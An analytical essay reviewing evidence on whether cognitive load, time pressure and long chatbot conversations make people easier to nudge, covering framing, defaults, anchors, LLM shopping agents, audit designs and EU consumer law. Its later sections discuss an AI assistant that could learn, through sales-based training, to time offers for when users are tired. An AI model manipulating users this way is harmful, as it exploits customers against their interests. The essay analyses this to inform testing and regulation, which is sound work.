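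This evidence is weaker than the review's conclusion suggests. Of the studies just described, only Brunner's is about load itself. The others concern capacity and self-control, which differ between people for many other reasons. De Ridder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the comparison groups were thinking carefully. If they weren't, the studies compared distracted people with people who were choosing just as automatically. The review also counts findings without pooling effect sizes, so it can't show how large an effect of load these studies could have missed.

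### When a nudge closes a gap

Two studies in the review found a different pattern. Cheung and colleagues (2017) told some participants that most people preferred the healthy food. Hungry participants made fewer healthy choices than those who had eaten, but only when they were not told this. Koenigstorfer and colleagues (2014) found that traffic-light labels on food likewise removed the difference between shoppers with low and high self-control.

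De Ridder and colleagues conclude that these nudges protect people in a weak moment without making them more nudgeable. But if susceptibility means how much a nudge changes people's choices, the pattern means they are more susceptible. Suppose that without the message, 60% of people who have eaten and 40% of hungry people choose the healthy food, and that with the message, 60% of both groups do. The message then has no effect on people who have eaten but raises the share of hungry people choosing the healthy food by 20 percentage points.

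These two studies are only modest evidence that people in a weak moment are easier to nudge. Hunger isn't cognitive load, and it affects what people want as well as how much they think. The review also describes a difference in one condition and none in the other, which could appear even if the interaction were small and not significant.

Both studies are also about nudges toward healthy food, which many people already want to eat. A tired traveller may not usually buy insurance, so a message that most passengers buy it might not bring her back to her usual choice.

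### What people already want

The evidence is better for de Ridder and colleagues' suggestion that nudges work best on people without firm preferences. In one study, a default that encouraged hotel guests to reuse towels had a much smaller effect on guests who were already environmentally conscious, since they would have reused them anyway. A message about what other people did had more influence in a task that participants cared little about, and on people who felt torn between the options.

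Load would matter here if it made people lose track of what they want. If the traveller only vaguely recalls that her bank account includes some cover, load could leave her without a clear preference and make her easier to nudge. De Ridder and colleagues also mention initial research in which people with low self-control responded somewhat less to nudges than people with high self-control. This is the opposite of what one would expect if nudges worked because people failed to resist them.

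Most of the relevant studies that de Ridder and colleagues reviewed suggest that people with low incomes or little education keep financial defaults more often. Some researchers attribute this to scarce cognitive resources, but the review found no evidence that such scarcity strengthens defaults. Bruns tested the idea in a public goods game in 2019 and reported "no evidence that distracted people are easier to nudge".

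### Framing under a memory load

Most research on nudges other than defaults has been about framing. In 2008, Whitney, Rinehart and Hinson gave people an imaginary sum of money and let them either keep part of it for certain or gamble on keeping all or nothing. The researchers described the certain option as an amount kept on some trials and as an amount lost on others. On half of the trials, participants also had to remember a string of random letters.

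In *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues (2023) found that people gambled more when the options were worded as losses, whether or not they were also doing a letter task that added cognitive load. The task made people gamble less overall, but it did not increase the framing effect.

The later experiment by Hinson and colleagues, which came from the same research group and used similar letters, found that load widened the framing gap by 10 points. Their fitted curves show where this came from. For each group they estimated

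probability of gambling = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + bx))

where x is the expected value of the gamble, b is how strongly that value affects choices, and c is the general inclination to gamble. For a gamble worth nothing on average, the estimates imply these probabilities:

| | No load | Five letters to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option is a gain | 49% | 35% |
| Certain option is a loss | 57% | 52% |
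| Framing gap | 8 points | 17 points |

Load made people gamble less in both cases, as in 2008, but mostly when the alternative was a sure gain. It also roughly halved b, from about 0.06 to 0.03, so the gamble's value influenced their choices less.

Hinson and colleagues also asked a question about the options after every choice, such as whether the certain amount had been $5. The framing gap was large when people answered wrongly and small when they answered correctly. People remembering letters scored about 11 percentage points lower on these questions and made their choices almost a second faster. The researchers concluded that load made people engage less with the choice and fall back on the bias. Similarly, in Altmann and colleagues' experiment, people remembering seven digits often didn't look at the sums.

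There are reasons to be cautious about the 10 points. In the overall analysis of how often people gambled, the interaction between load and framing was not reliable across the four groups. The comparison between the letters and no load gave p = 0.016, which rises to about 0.05 after correcting for the three such comparisons. The certain option was also actually a $5 gain on some trials and a $5 loss on others, so people who gambled more when facing the loss may have been responding to the $10 difference rather than the wording.

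The two experiments' results may also differ because of the choices they offered. In 2008, the certain option and the gamble were mostly worth the same on average, so careful thought could not identify a better choice. In 2019, one option was better on most trials. If load matters mainly when thinking would have changed the answer, it should have had more effect in 2019, as it did. But the 2019 study had about 19 people per group, so chance is an equally good explanation.

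### Framing with one second to decide

Time limits have a clearer effect. In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) had 195 students at the University of California, Irvine, make hundreds of choices between a sure amount and a gamble. For example, a student with $78 might choose between "Keep $20" (or, worded as a loss, "Lose $58") and a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping it all. Students had one second to choose in one block of trials and no time limit in the other.

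| Share choosing the gamble | No limit | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option worded as keeping money | 40% | 31% |
| Certain option worded as losing money | 59% | 65% |
| Framing effect | 19 points | 34 points |

The interaction is 15 points. Its reported F-value of 76.18 implies a standard error of about 1.7 points (15 / √76.18), so the 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 18 points. This estimate is far more precise than any of the memory-load results because each student made 288 of these choices and served as their own comparison.

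Time may not have been the only thing that changed. In the fast block, students were told to respond quickly. In the slow block, most had to maximize their money and saw after every trial how much they had earned, which also gave them more reason to think about money.

Students in the fast block took 0.56 seconds on average, which may be enough to read "Keep $20" but not to weigh it against a pie chart. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021, *Time to Pay Attention?*) found evidence for this kind of explanation in a preregistered replication with 40 students. Time limits shifted people's early attention toward cues that predicted a reward and made them stop looking sooner, which together amplified the framing effect. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026, *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*) also tracked eye movements, with 26 people in their first experiment. Time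 pressure again strengthened the framing effect, and people looked at fewer things for less time. People under time pressure also took more risks to avoid a loss when the certain option came second.

Other time limits have had different effects. Guo and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Svenson and Benson in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects, which suggests that framing effects can also grow as people think. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes instead of reading them showed no effect of framing or time pressure on how much risk they took. So the results from one-second choices apply best to choices that people make almost immediately.

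### People with less working memory to begin with

In *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) found that, among 86 participants, those with high working memory capacity showed a pronounced framing effect and those with low capacity didn't. If load widened framing effects by using up working memory, we would expect the opposite, with people who have less working memory showing larger effects even when they have nothing to remember.

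Bogdanov and colleagues registered their method and analysis, then repeated the study with 425 North Americans, adding two more tests of working memory and five more framing problems. Working memory capacity made no significant difference to the framing effect, and the data were 3 to 10 times as likely if it made no difference as if it did. This is good evidence against the 2010 result but only indirect evidence about load, because people with a small working memory may have learned to cope with it, while someone suddenly holding five letters in mind has not.

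Bogdanov and colleagues point out that several theories predict no relationship. Under the default-interventionist model, people correct a quick answer only if something alerts them to a conflict. Each person in the experiment saw only one wording of a problem, and someone who reads that 200 people will be saved has no cue that someone else is reading about 400 deaths. People who see both wordings have a chance to notice that they describe the same outcome, and working memory could help them do so.

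Another theory is that framing effects come from how people interpret the wording. Someone who reads that 25 of the 100 people trapped in a tunnel will be saved may take this to mean at least 25, which makes the certain plan look better than it is. Reading that 75 will die may make it look worse. This is an ordinary inference from language, so there is no particular reason to expect load to strengthen it.

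The results don't fit the first of these ideas, which suggests that load should increase framing effects only when people see both wordings. In the 2008 experiment, people saw both wordings and load made no difference, while the largest apparent effect in the chatbot experiments came from a problem that each person saw in only one wording.

### Anchors

An anchor is a number that pulls people's answers toward it, such as a suggested donation of £50. The anchoring effect is the difference between the average answers of people who see a high anchor and people who see a low one. If people give £30 on average after a suggestion of £50 and £15 after a suggestion of £5, the effect is £15.

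One explanation of anchoring is that people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a figure that seems reasonable. Each adjustment takes thought, so people under load should stop sooner and end up closer to the anchor. Another explanation is that the anchor makes people think of reasons why the number might be right. If so, load could weaken the effect, because thinking of reasons also takes attention.

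Deck and Jahedi's 2015 experiment supports the first prediction. The same people were more susceptible to anchoring when they had to remember eight digits than when they had to remember one. But some people may have confused the digits with the anchor, so the result is weak evidence until it is repeated with people remembering dots or spoken letters instead.

### Decoys and compromises

Suppose the airline offers the traveller a basic policy for £15 and a full policy for £30. If it adds a third policy that costs £32 and covers less than the full one, the full policy may become more popular, even though nobody wants the third. This is called the attraction or decoy effect. In the compromise effect, a very expensive policy makes the middle one look reasonable.

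Both effects require people to compare options. The traveller has to notice that the £32 policy is worse than the £30 one before the comparison can make the £30 one look good. Guo and colleagues cite experiments by Pettibone (2012) and by Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote (2014) in which effects of this kind emerged when people deliberated for longer. That fits models in which people gather evidence about the options gradually, comparing them as they go.

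If load, like time pressure, cuts comparisons short, it should weaken decoys, and a tired traveller would be harder to steer with them than a rested traveller. This is an inference from experiments on time pressure, and load may act differently because it leaves people free to take longer. Tiredness could make an airline's decoy less effective and a pre-ticked box on the same page more effective.

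The middle-item studies in the nudgeability review don't settle the question because they are about where an item sits in a row, which a person can see without comparing prices or cover.

### Sunk costs

The traveller can't get her forty minutes back, so they are also a sunk cost. If the assistant has found her a poor connection, she might accept it just to avoid wasting that time. This would be the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it.

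In the last of four studies in *The feeling of throwing good money after bad* (Dijkstra and Hong, 2019), people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk imagined being bored by a hotel film or a hobby project. In one version of each scenario, they had paid $10.95 for the film or worked on the project for years. In the other, the film was free or the project had just begun. They rated what they would do from 1 (carry on) to 5 (stop at once) while remembering an easy or a hard pattern of check marks. The analysis included 127 people.

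| Average rating | Little or no investment | Earlier investment | Sunk-cost effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pattern | 4.13 | 3.47 | 0.66 |
| Hard pattern | 4.55 | 4.01 | 0.54 |

People with the hard pattern were more willing to stop in both versions, so their choices were better by the usual standard. The sunk-cost effect was 0.12 smaller under the heavier load. Dijkstra and Hong don't report a test of this interaction, but their other statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to +0.3, so load could have nearly removed the effect or increased it by up to about two-fifths.

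Dijkstra and Hong found that people who felt worse about a scenario were more likely to carry on, and that this link was much stronger under the heavier load than the lighter one. They conclude that people can protect themselves from the sunk-cost fallacy by avoiding mental strain. But the people under the heavier load committed the fallacy slightly less on average, and a stronger link between feelings and choices doesn't mean that people choose worse on average.

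### Old associations and habits

Load may also make people rely more on what they already know. In experiments by Baror and Bar, people learned pairs of words and later had to pick which of two words had gone with a cue. Someone who had learned "doctor" with "lamp" might see "doctor" and have to choose between "lamp" and "nurse". People remembering six digits made more mistakes than people remembering two when the wrong word was one they already associated with the cue, but load made little difference when the wrong word was unrelated.

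Baror and Bar found similar interactions for associations that people had picked up by chance during the experiment, first with words and then with pictures. Each experiment had between 43 and 50 people. The F-value reported for the pictures, 4.64, is probably a copying error, because it is the same as the F-value for the words and doesn't match the effect size and p-value reported with it.

These were memory tests with right and wrong answers, so they did not measure people's preferences. But if the result carries over to choices, load should strengthen nudges that agree with people's existing associations, such as a familiar brand at the top of a list, and weaken nudges that depend on learning something new.

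Falling back on habit can mean switching choices. Ivan, Banks and colleagues (2018), in *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load*, had 16 students play a guessing game against a computer that exploited any predictable pattern. Half of them counted backwards from 999 in threes while they played. These students switched more often after a loss, but were no more likely to repeat a choice that had just won. A second version of the game with 25 adults had the same result.

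Results from small experiments on load and choice don't always replicate. *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load* reports a preregistered replication of a study in which load improved people's strategy in a repeated choice between two options. The effect did not appear in the replication, which had 162 participants, more than five times the original number.

### The evidence by type of nudge

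Counting papers, and including studies of time limits, capacity, hunger and self-control where they bear on the question:

| Nudge | Number of studies | Direction | Was the interaction itself tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, under load | 3, including the chatbot experiments | No change in one, larger in one, uncertain after chatbot dialogues | Yes, but the evidence for a larger effect is weak |
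| Framing, under time pressure | 5 | Larger in three, smaller in one, no effect in one | Yes, most precisely by Guo and colleagues |
| Anchoring | 1, on load | Larger | Yes, by comparing the same people under light and heavy load |
| Decoy and compromise options | 2, on deliberation time | Smaller with less time | Not for load |
| Item in the middle of a row | 2, on self-control | No change | Yes |
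| Message about what most people choose | 1, on hunger | Larger among hungry people | Unclear, since the review gives only the pattern |
| Traffic-light food labels | 1, on self-control | Larger among people with low self-control | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Snacks placed nearer or farther away | 2, on cognitive capacity | No change | Yes |
| Tongs that make snacks harder to take | 1, on load | No change | Yes |

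## What this implies for AI systems that add load

An airline's chat assistant can occupy a traveller for forty minutes and then present the insurance offer itself. This combination worries some researchers, and the argument behind the worry has four steps:

1. Working with an assistant takes up people's attention or tires them.
2. The same assistant then presents a default or a recommendation.
3. People with less attention to spare follow defaults and recommendations more often.
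4. An assistant can therefore steer people more easily than a web page could.

The second step is true of any assistant that sells or recommends something. The evidence for the first and third steps is thinner, and most of it comes from studies of people at work rather than people shopping.

### Whether assistants add load or remove it

An assistant's effect on load depends on how much of the work it does. Pilli and Nallur cite two earlier studies in which chatbots reduced the load of a task. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared several kinds of assistant for creative work. People reported more workload with an assistant that asked them questions than with an ordinary one (d = 0.45), and the gap was larger against an assistant that led the work itself (d = 0.86). An assistant that rebooks the traveller's flight and asks for one confirmation probably saves her effort, while one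 that asks her to compare fifteen connections adds to it.

People may not notice the load, however. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, half of them with Google's Gemini chatbot. A small motor buzzed on each student's arm or shoulder every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. Slower presses indicate that the main task is using more attention. Excluding periods when they were typing, students responded 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot, but their ratings of their own workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire were no higher.

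The students were also 6.9% slower during a quiz after each program, when they could no longer use the chatbot. That could mean the load outlasts the conversation, which it must do for the worry about the traveller to be justified. But the program stayed on the screen during the quiz, and some students said they had skimmed the code or read only the chatbot's explanation, so they may have had more reading left to do.

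*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little step-by-step guidance. Most said agents reduced their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. An approval request resembles a pre-ticked box, since agreeing is the easiest way to carry on. But the survey can't show whether load was the reason, because people also stop reading requests that have always been harmless.

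Office workers report something similar. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 American employees for Boston Consulting Group in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI. Rogelberg's *'AI brain fry' is real* (2026) reports that those whose AI use needed close oversight had 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, by their own account. These differences are between different people, and those who oversee a lot of AI may have had more demanding jobs to begin with.

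How a conversation unfolds may matter more than its length. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with help from GPT-4o. They estimated load from the transcripts, separating the difficulty of the task from clutter, such as irrelevant or disconnected material. Clutter was about three times as strongly associated with worse work as difficulty was, and the strongest predictor of decline was the model changing the subject. An insurance offer in the middle of a rebooking is such a change of subject. The study can't show that clutter caused the worse work, because people who are doing badly may also have more cluttered conversations.

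### Following AI advice when short of time

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of time pressure on AI advice, and few have tested memory load. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts did the task again and could see an AI system's estimates. They had limited time for half of the images in each round. The researchers measured reliance by how far an expert's answer moved toward the AI's:

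reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − AI| + |final − initial|)

Reliance is 0 if the expert ignored the AI and 1 if she adopted its answer. It averaged 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. If an expert's first answer was 40% and the AI's was 60%, these averages give final answers of 49.6% and 50.8%, so the time limit moved the answer by about one percentage point.

Experts gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI estimate in about 7% of cases. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Some of the extra reliance on AI under time pressure may have been sensible, because the experts were less accurate on their own when rushed and the AI offset part of that loss, which made its advice more useful.

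*Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as well established that time pressure increases reliance on AI. It proposes a measure of this reliance and tests the measure by checking whether programmers with one hour score higher than programmers with four. But Rosbach and colleagues describe the earlier findings as mixed, with one study reporting less reliance on automation in time-critical situations.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) discusses two studies that showed people the AI's recommendation at different points. When the recommendation came first, time pressure may have kept people close to it. When people decided before seeing it, those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In both cases, people in a hurry seem to have stayed with whatever came first. If this holds for tired people too, tiredness would make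 users more likely to follow an assistant that opens with a recommendation, and less likely to follow one that asks for their opinion first.

Unlike a default, a recommendation also has to be read. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people took less algorithmic advice when it was harder to process. Three paragraphs on the benefits of insurance might therefore influence a tired traveller less than a rested one, even if a pre-ticked box influences the tired traveller at least as much. Lepine and colleagues found that professionals used more AI-written content when clutter increased, and that this link was stronger among the more experienced ones. So load may lead people to use more AI output that they can paste in, but take less AI advice that they have to weigh.

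### Two separate risks

Even if load makes no difference to defaults, as the amenities experiment suggests, an airline that preselects insurance for its own benefit still sells a lot of unwanted insurance, because the default affects customers just as strongly whether or not they are under load.

Cognitive load could also strengthen these effects only slightly. In the chatbot experiments on the status quo, the best estimate was that a demanding conversation raised the effect from about 18 points to 22, with a wide margin of error. If a ticked box had effects of that size, then of every 22 extra policies sold because of the tick after a long conversation, shortening the conversation would prevent four and removing the tick would prevent all 22.

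If load does strengthen some nudges, companies could influence customers through the timing of an offer. Framing is the most likely candidate, although the evidence for it is weak. An airline could then sell more insurance by moving the offer from the start of the conversation to the end, without changing its wording. This could happen without anyone planning it. If a company trains an assistant on how many policies it sells, and offers sell better at the end, the training will favour late offers.

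An outsider could spot a pre-ticked box in a single screenshot, but would need many conversations, and some way of knowing how tired people were, to notice that an AI system makes offers when people are tired.

### Predicting what a user will choose

An assistant that could identify which users were easy to steer would make the timing problem worse. Pilli and Nallur tested whether language models could predict the choices of the people in their chatbot experiments. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the question alone, the question with the person's demographic details, or the question with those details and a transcript of the conversation so far. They report that the transcript improved predictions considerably in two of the six problems.

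The last column of this table shows how often you would have been right if you had guessed the more popular option for everyone. These figures come from counts of what people chose, except for the restaurants.

| Problem | Question only | With demographics | With transcript too | Always guessing the popular option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or public transport | 34% | 47% | 63% | 66% |
| Stock | 28% | 62% | 76% | 76% |
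| Budget | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| College job | 61% | 56% | 53% | about 59% |
| Tunnel accident | 52% | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Restaurants | 47% | 48% | 48% | at least 50% |

The two large improvements only made the model about as accurate as always guessing the most popular option. With the question alone, it mostly picked the risky stock, which few people wanted. With the transcript, it was right as often as if it had always picked the moderate stock. With the demographic details, with or without the transcript, it beat the popular option only in the tunnel problem, by four to six points. In that problem, assuming the usual framing effect for everyone would have been right about 62% of the time. So the results give little sign that the model learned anything about individuals.

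In another test that supports this, Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, and the accuracy of the models' predictions barely changed. They conclude that the models relied on the structure of the conversation, not on what people had said.

The models did somewhat better with groups. In 9 of 12 cases (six problems after each of two dialogues), either both the real and simulated participants showed a significant bias or neither did. In the other three, only the simulated participants did. But the simulated biases were often far from the real ones in size. In the college-jobs scenario after the simple dialogue, the status quo effect (Cohen's h) was 0.46 among people and 2.78 among simulated participants, nearly all of whom kept the job they had. That gap is hard to reconcile with Pilli and Nallur's claim in their February paper that the models reproduced human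 biases "with precision".

The models did worst at predicting how load changes a bias. With the full conversation, their best match with the human pattern was a correlation of 0.77 across the six problems (p = 0.07), which occurred when the model was prompted to be highly susceptible to biases. The human pattern was also an unreliable benchmark, because none of the six changes in bias was significant once the standard errors were corrected.

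Pilli and Nallur see both uses and dangers in such predictions. A designer could test a draft conversation on simulated users before real ones, and an assistant could present options more neutrally when a user seemed susceptible. But a seller could use the same prediction to choose the moment when a user is most likely to give in. Pilli and Nallur warn that this would not require much personal data.

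For now, ordinary experiments are a greater danger than predictions by language models. A seller with a million conversations can show the offer at random times and see which times sell best. It is easier to predict what someone will choose than whether a nudge will change their choice. A model may correctly predict that the traveller will buy insurance, but if she always buys it, the seller gains nothing by nudging her. Stronger models than those in the study may do better, although GPT-5 matched the human patterns less well than GPT-4.1 did.

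### Handing the choice to an agent

The traveller could avoid the load by having her own AI agent rebook the flight and deal with the insurance. The agent doesn't get tired, but it would still have to use the same web page.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested how 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, responded to nudges in a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six categories. For some agents, one product in each pair was already selected; for others, one was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction; the rest saw no nudge. The researchers varied which product they nudged, so agents that ignored the nudges would pick the nudged product half of the time.

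Half of the agents ran with the model's reasoning switched off, and the other half with it set to high.

| Share choosing the nudged product | No nudge | Preselected | Labelled as most satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Reasoning high | about 50% | 86% | 98% |

Both nudges had very large effects, larger than among the people in the original experiment. More reasoning weakened the default's effect by about 6 percentage points and strengthened the satisfaction label's by about 2. The second change was small in percentage points, despite an odds ratio of 1.71, because 96% of choices already followed the label.

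The results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without high reasoning but only 48% with it, so the default no longer had any effect. The label's effect grew most among agents using the small GPT-5.4-mini, where the share following the label rose from 91% to 99%.

It is less clear that these agents were making mistakes. Their instructions were to choose whichever product they preferred, with no budget, diet or brand specified. Choosing the product that customers liked most is a reasonable way to shop for a stranger, and keeping the preselected product when two are similar does little harm. A harder test would give the agent a preference, such as "no insurance unless it covers missed connections", and check whether it still keeps a preselected option that conflicts with that preference.

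Switching off a model's reasoning resembles loading a person's memory only in that the model does less work before it chooses. Companies have a reason to switch it off, because reasoning costs money. If doing so makes agents more likely to accept defaults, a cheap shopping agent could be easier to exploit than an expensive one.

Halimeh and colleagues suggest that agents recheck important actions against the user's stated criteria before confirming them, and that websites mark preselected options in a form agents can read. But users who delegate will usually still have to give final approval. If the request is "Confirm booking, £642?" and the price includes insurance, the user faces a default again, and Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that many people will approve it without looking closely.

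### A test for developers and auditors

An airline could test whether its own assistant exploits tired customers by randomly assigning travellers to a short or a demanding version of the same rebooking, for example with three connections to choose from or fifteen. It would separately randomize whether the insurance box starts empty or ticked. Comparing conversations that happened to be short or long wouldn't work, because people with complicated trips have longer conversations and may also need insurance more.

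The airline should decide in advance how large a change in the default's effect would matter. With a bound of 5 percentage points and the shares assumed in the earlier equivalence calculation, it would need about 3,200 people per group, or 12,600 in all. An airline could easily test that many people, though it would be a large sample for a university.

Some travellers should rate the mental demand of the rebooking without seeing the offer, so that the choice can't affect their ratings. Since the students with the chatbot didn't notice their extra load, a small laboratory group could also do the button-pressing task.

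The test should also measure regret, because extra sales alone don't show harm. Cancellations are a poor measure, since a person who didn't bother to untick a box may not bother to cancel the policy either. A better way is to write to everyone a few days later, describe the policy and its price, and ask them to choose again with nothing preselected and no cost for changing their mind. Results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

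| | Bought, short conversation | Bought, long conversation | Bought and later reversed, short | Bought and later reversed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 30% | 32% | 3% | 4% |
| Ticked box | 50% | 56% | 9% | 14% |
| Effect of the tick | 20 points | 24 points | 6 points | 10 points |

The tick increased insurance purchases by 4 percentage points more after a long conversation, but it also increased regretted purchases by 4 points more, so the extra sales didn't benefit customers. These figures are shares of everyone in the group. Comparing regret only among buyers would be misleading, because the tick and the long conversation both change who buys.

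It would also help to vary whether the default is a good one. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on writing with AI, gave students four sound suggestions and four deliberately flawed ones. An auditor could likewise preselect a suitable policy for some people and an unsuitable one for others. If load increased acceptance of both, people would be relying on the default more. If it increased acceptance of only the unsuitable policies, they would be failing to notice the problem, as people did with wrong sums in Altmann and colleagues' experiment.

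Auditors without access to a company's customers could start from Pilli and Nallur's chatbots, whose code is public, but would need far more participants per group than the original experiments had, and a choice that involves real money.

### Design options

The simplest change is to leave the box empty or require a yes or no. Neither version has a default, so load has no default effect to strengthen. Requiring an answer draws attention to that choice, which can worsen performance on another task. A tired person may also answer carelessly, though careless answers would not be tilted toward the seller.

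An assistant could also ask about insurance before the rebooking starts, while the traveller is fresh. Stating her preference first should weaken the effect of any later default. But asking early would change the subject when she wants to talk about her cancelled flight. The assistant could ask just one general question at the start, such as whether she already has travel cover, and use the answer later.

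In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) describe an AI system that can show its recommendation immediately, only after the person has made her own choice, or only if she asks for it after choosing. They would use the immediate version only when the system is very confident and has a better record than people do. They offer no data, but the studies of time pressure, in which people stayed near whatever came first, suggest that the order matters most when people are hurried. Asking people to choose first would therefore protect them from bad recommendations but make good ones less useful.

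Some evidence supports a waiting period. In Ortmann and colleagues' insurance experiment, a fixed 45-second wait removed the default effect, but the task was a calculation and the wait gave participants time to do it. More time may not help people who spend it finding reasons to agree. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide and tended to defer more often to wrong AI recommendations. A forced wait at the end of forty minutes would also annoy almost everyone. If an offer isn't urgent, sending it the next day gives people time and rest.

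Prompts that make people think about their own use of AI show some promise. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received this kind of feedback had about half the odds of leaving an answer to the assistant (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00), and they later did better without help. The result is borderline, since the reported p-value of 0.026 is one-sided. Rewarding effort didn't have the same benefit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found no significant difference in reported load between the types of prompt it compared. But an assistant's questions do add to workload, so a designer who adds reflective questions to a long conversation may increase the load she is worried about.

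### What EU law covers

Since 2008, the EU's regulation on air services has required airlines to sell optional extras on an opt-in basis, which rules out pre-ticked boxes. In 2012 the Court of Justice applied this to flight cancellation insurance from a separate insurer. For most other purchases, the Consumer Rights Directive entitles buyers to a refund of any extra payment obtained through a preselected option. These rules apply whether or not the buyer was tired, so nobody has to prove that cognitive load made the default more effective.

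They don't apply to an assistant that asks "Shall I add the cover most passengers choose?" after forty minutes of rebooking, because the customer has to opt in. Several broader laws could apply, but none fits well.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It covers only techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An unwanted £15 insurance policy would rarely meet the last condition, though a loan or an investment might. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but that list doesn't include tiredness.

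The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, even if no significant harm results. But this ban covers services such as marketplaces and social networks, so an airline's own booking assistant probably falls outside it. The ban also doesn't apply to practices that the EU's data protection or unfair-trading rules already cover.

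European regulators have dealt with overloading most directly in data protection. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on deceptive design in social media list "overloading" as its own category, defined as burying users in requests, information or options so that they share more data than they intended. The guidelines concern consent to the use of personal data, so they would apply if an assistant wore a user down into sharing her contacts, but not if it wore her down into buying insurance.

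That leaves the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers sellers in general. It judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer who is reasonably observant, and a person at the end of a long conversation may be less observant than that. In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian lender had sold unrelated insurance together with personal loans, and the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. The Court didn't treat selling the two together as unfair in itself, but it allowed a national authority that has found a practice unfair to require a reflection period between the two contracts, subject to conditions.

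An authority using this against a badly timed offer would still have to show that the timing changed what people bought, most directly through the randomized test described above. The European Commission also consulted in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which would address deceptive design more broadly but is not yet law.
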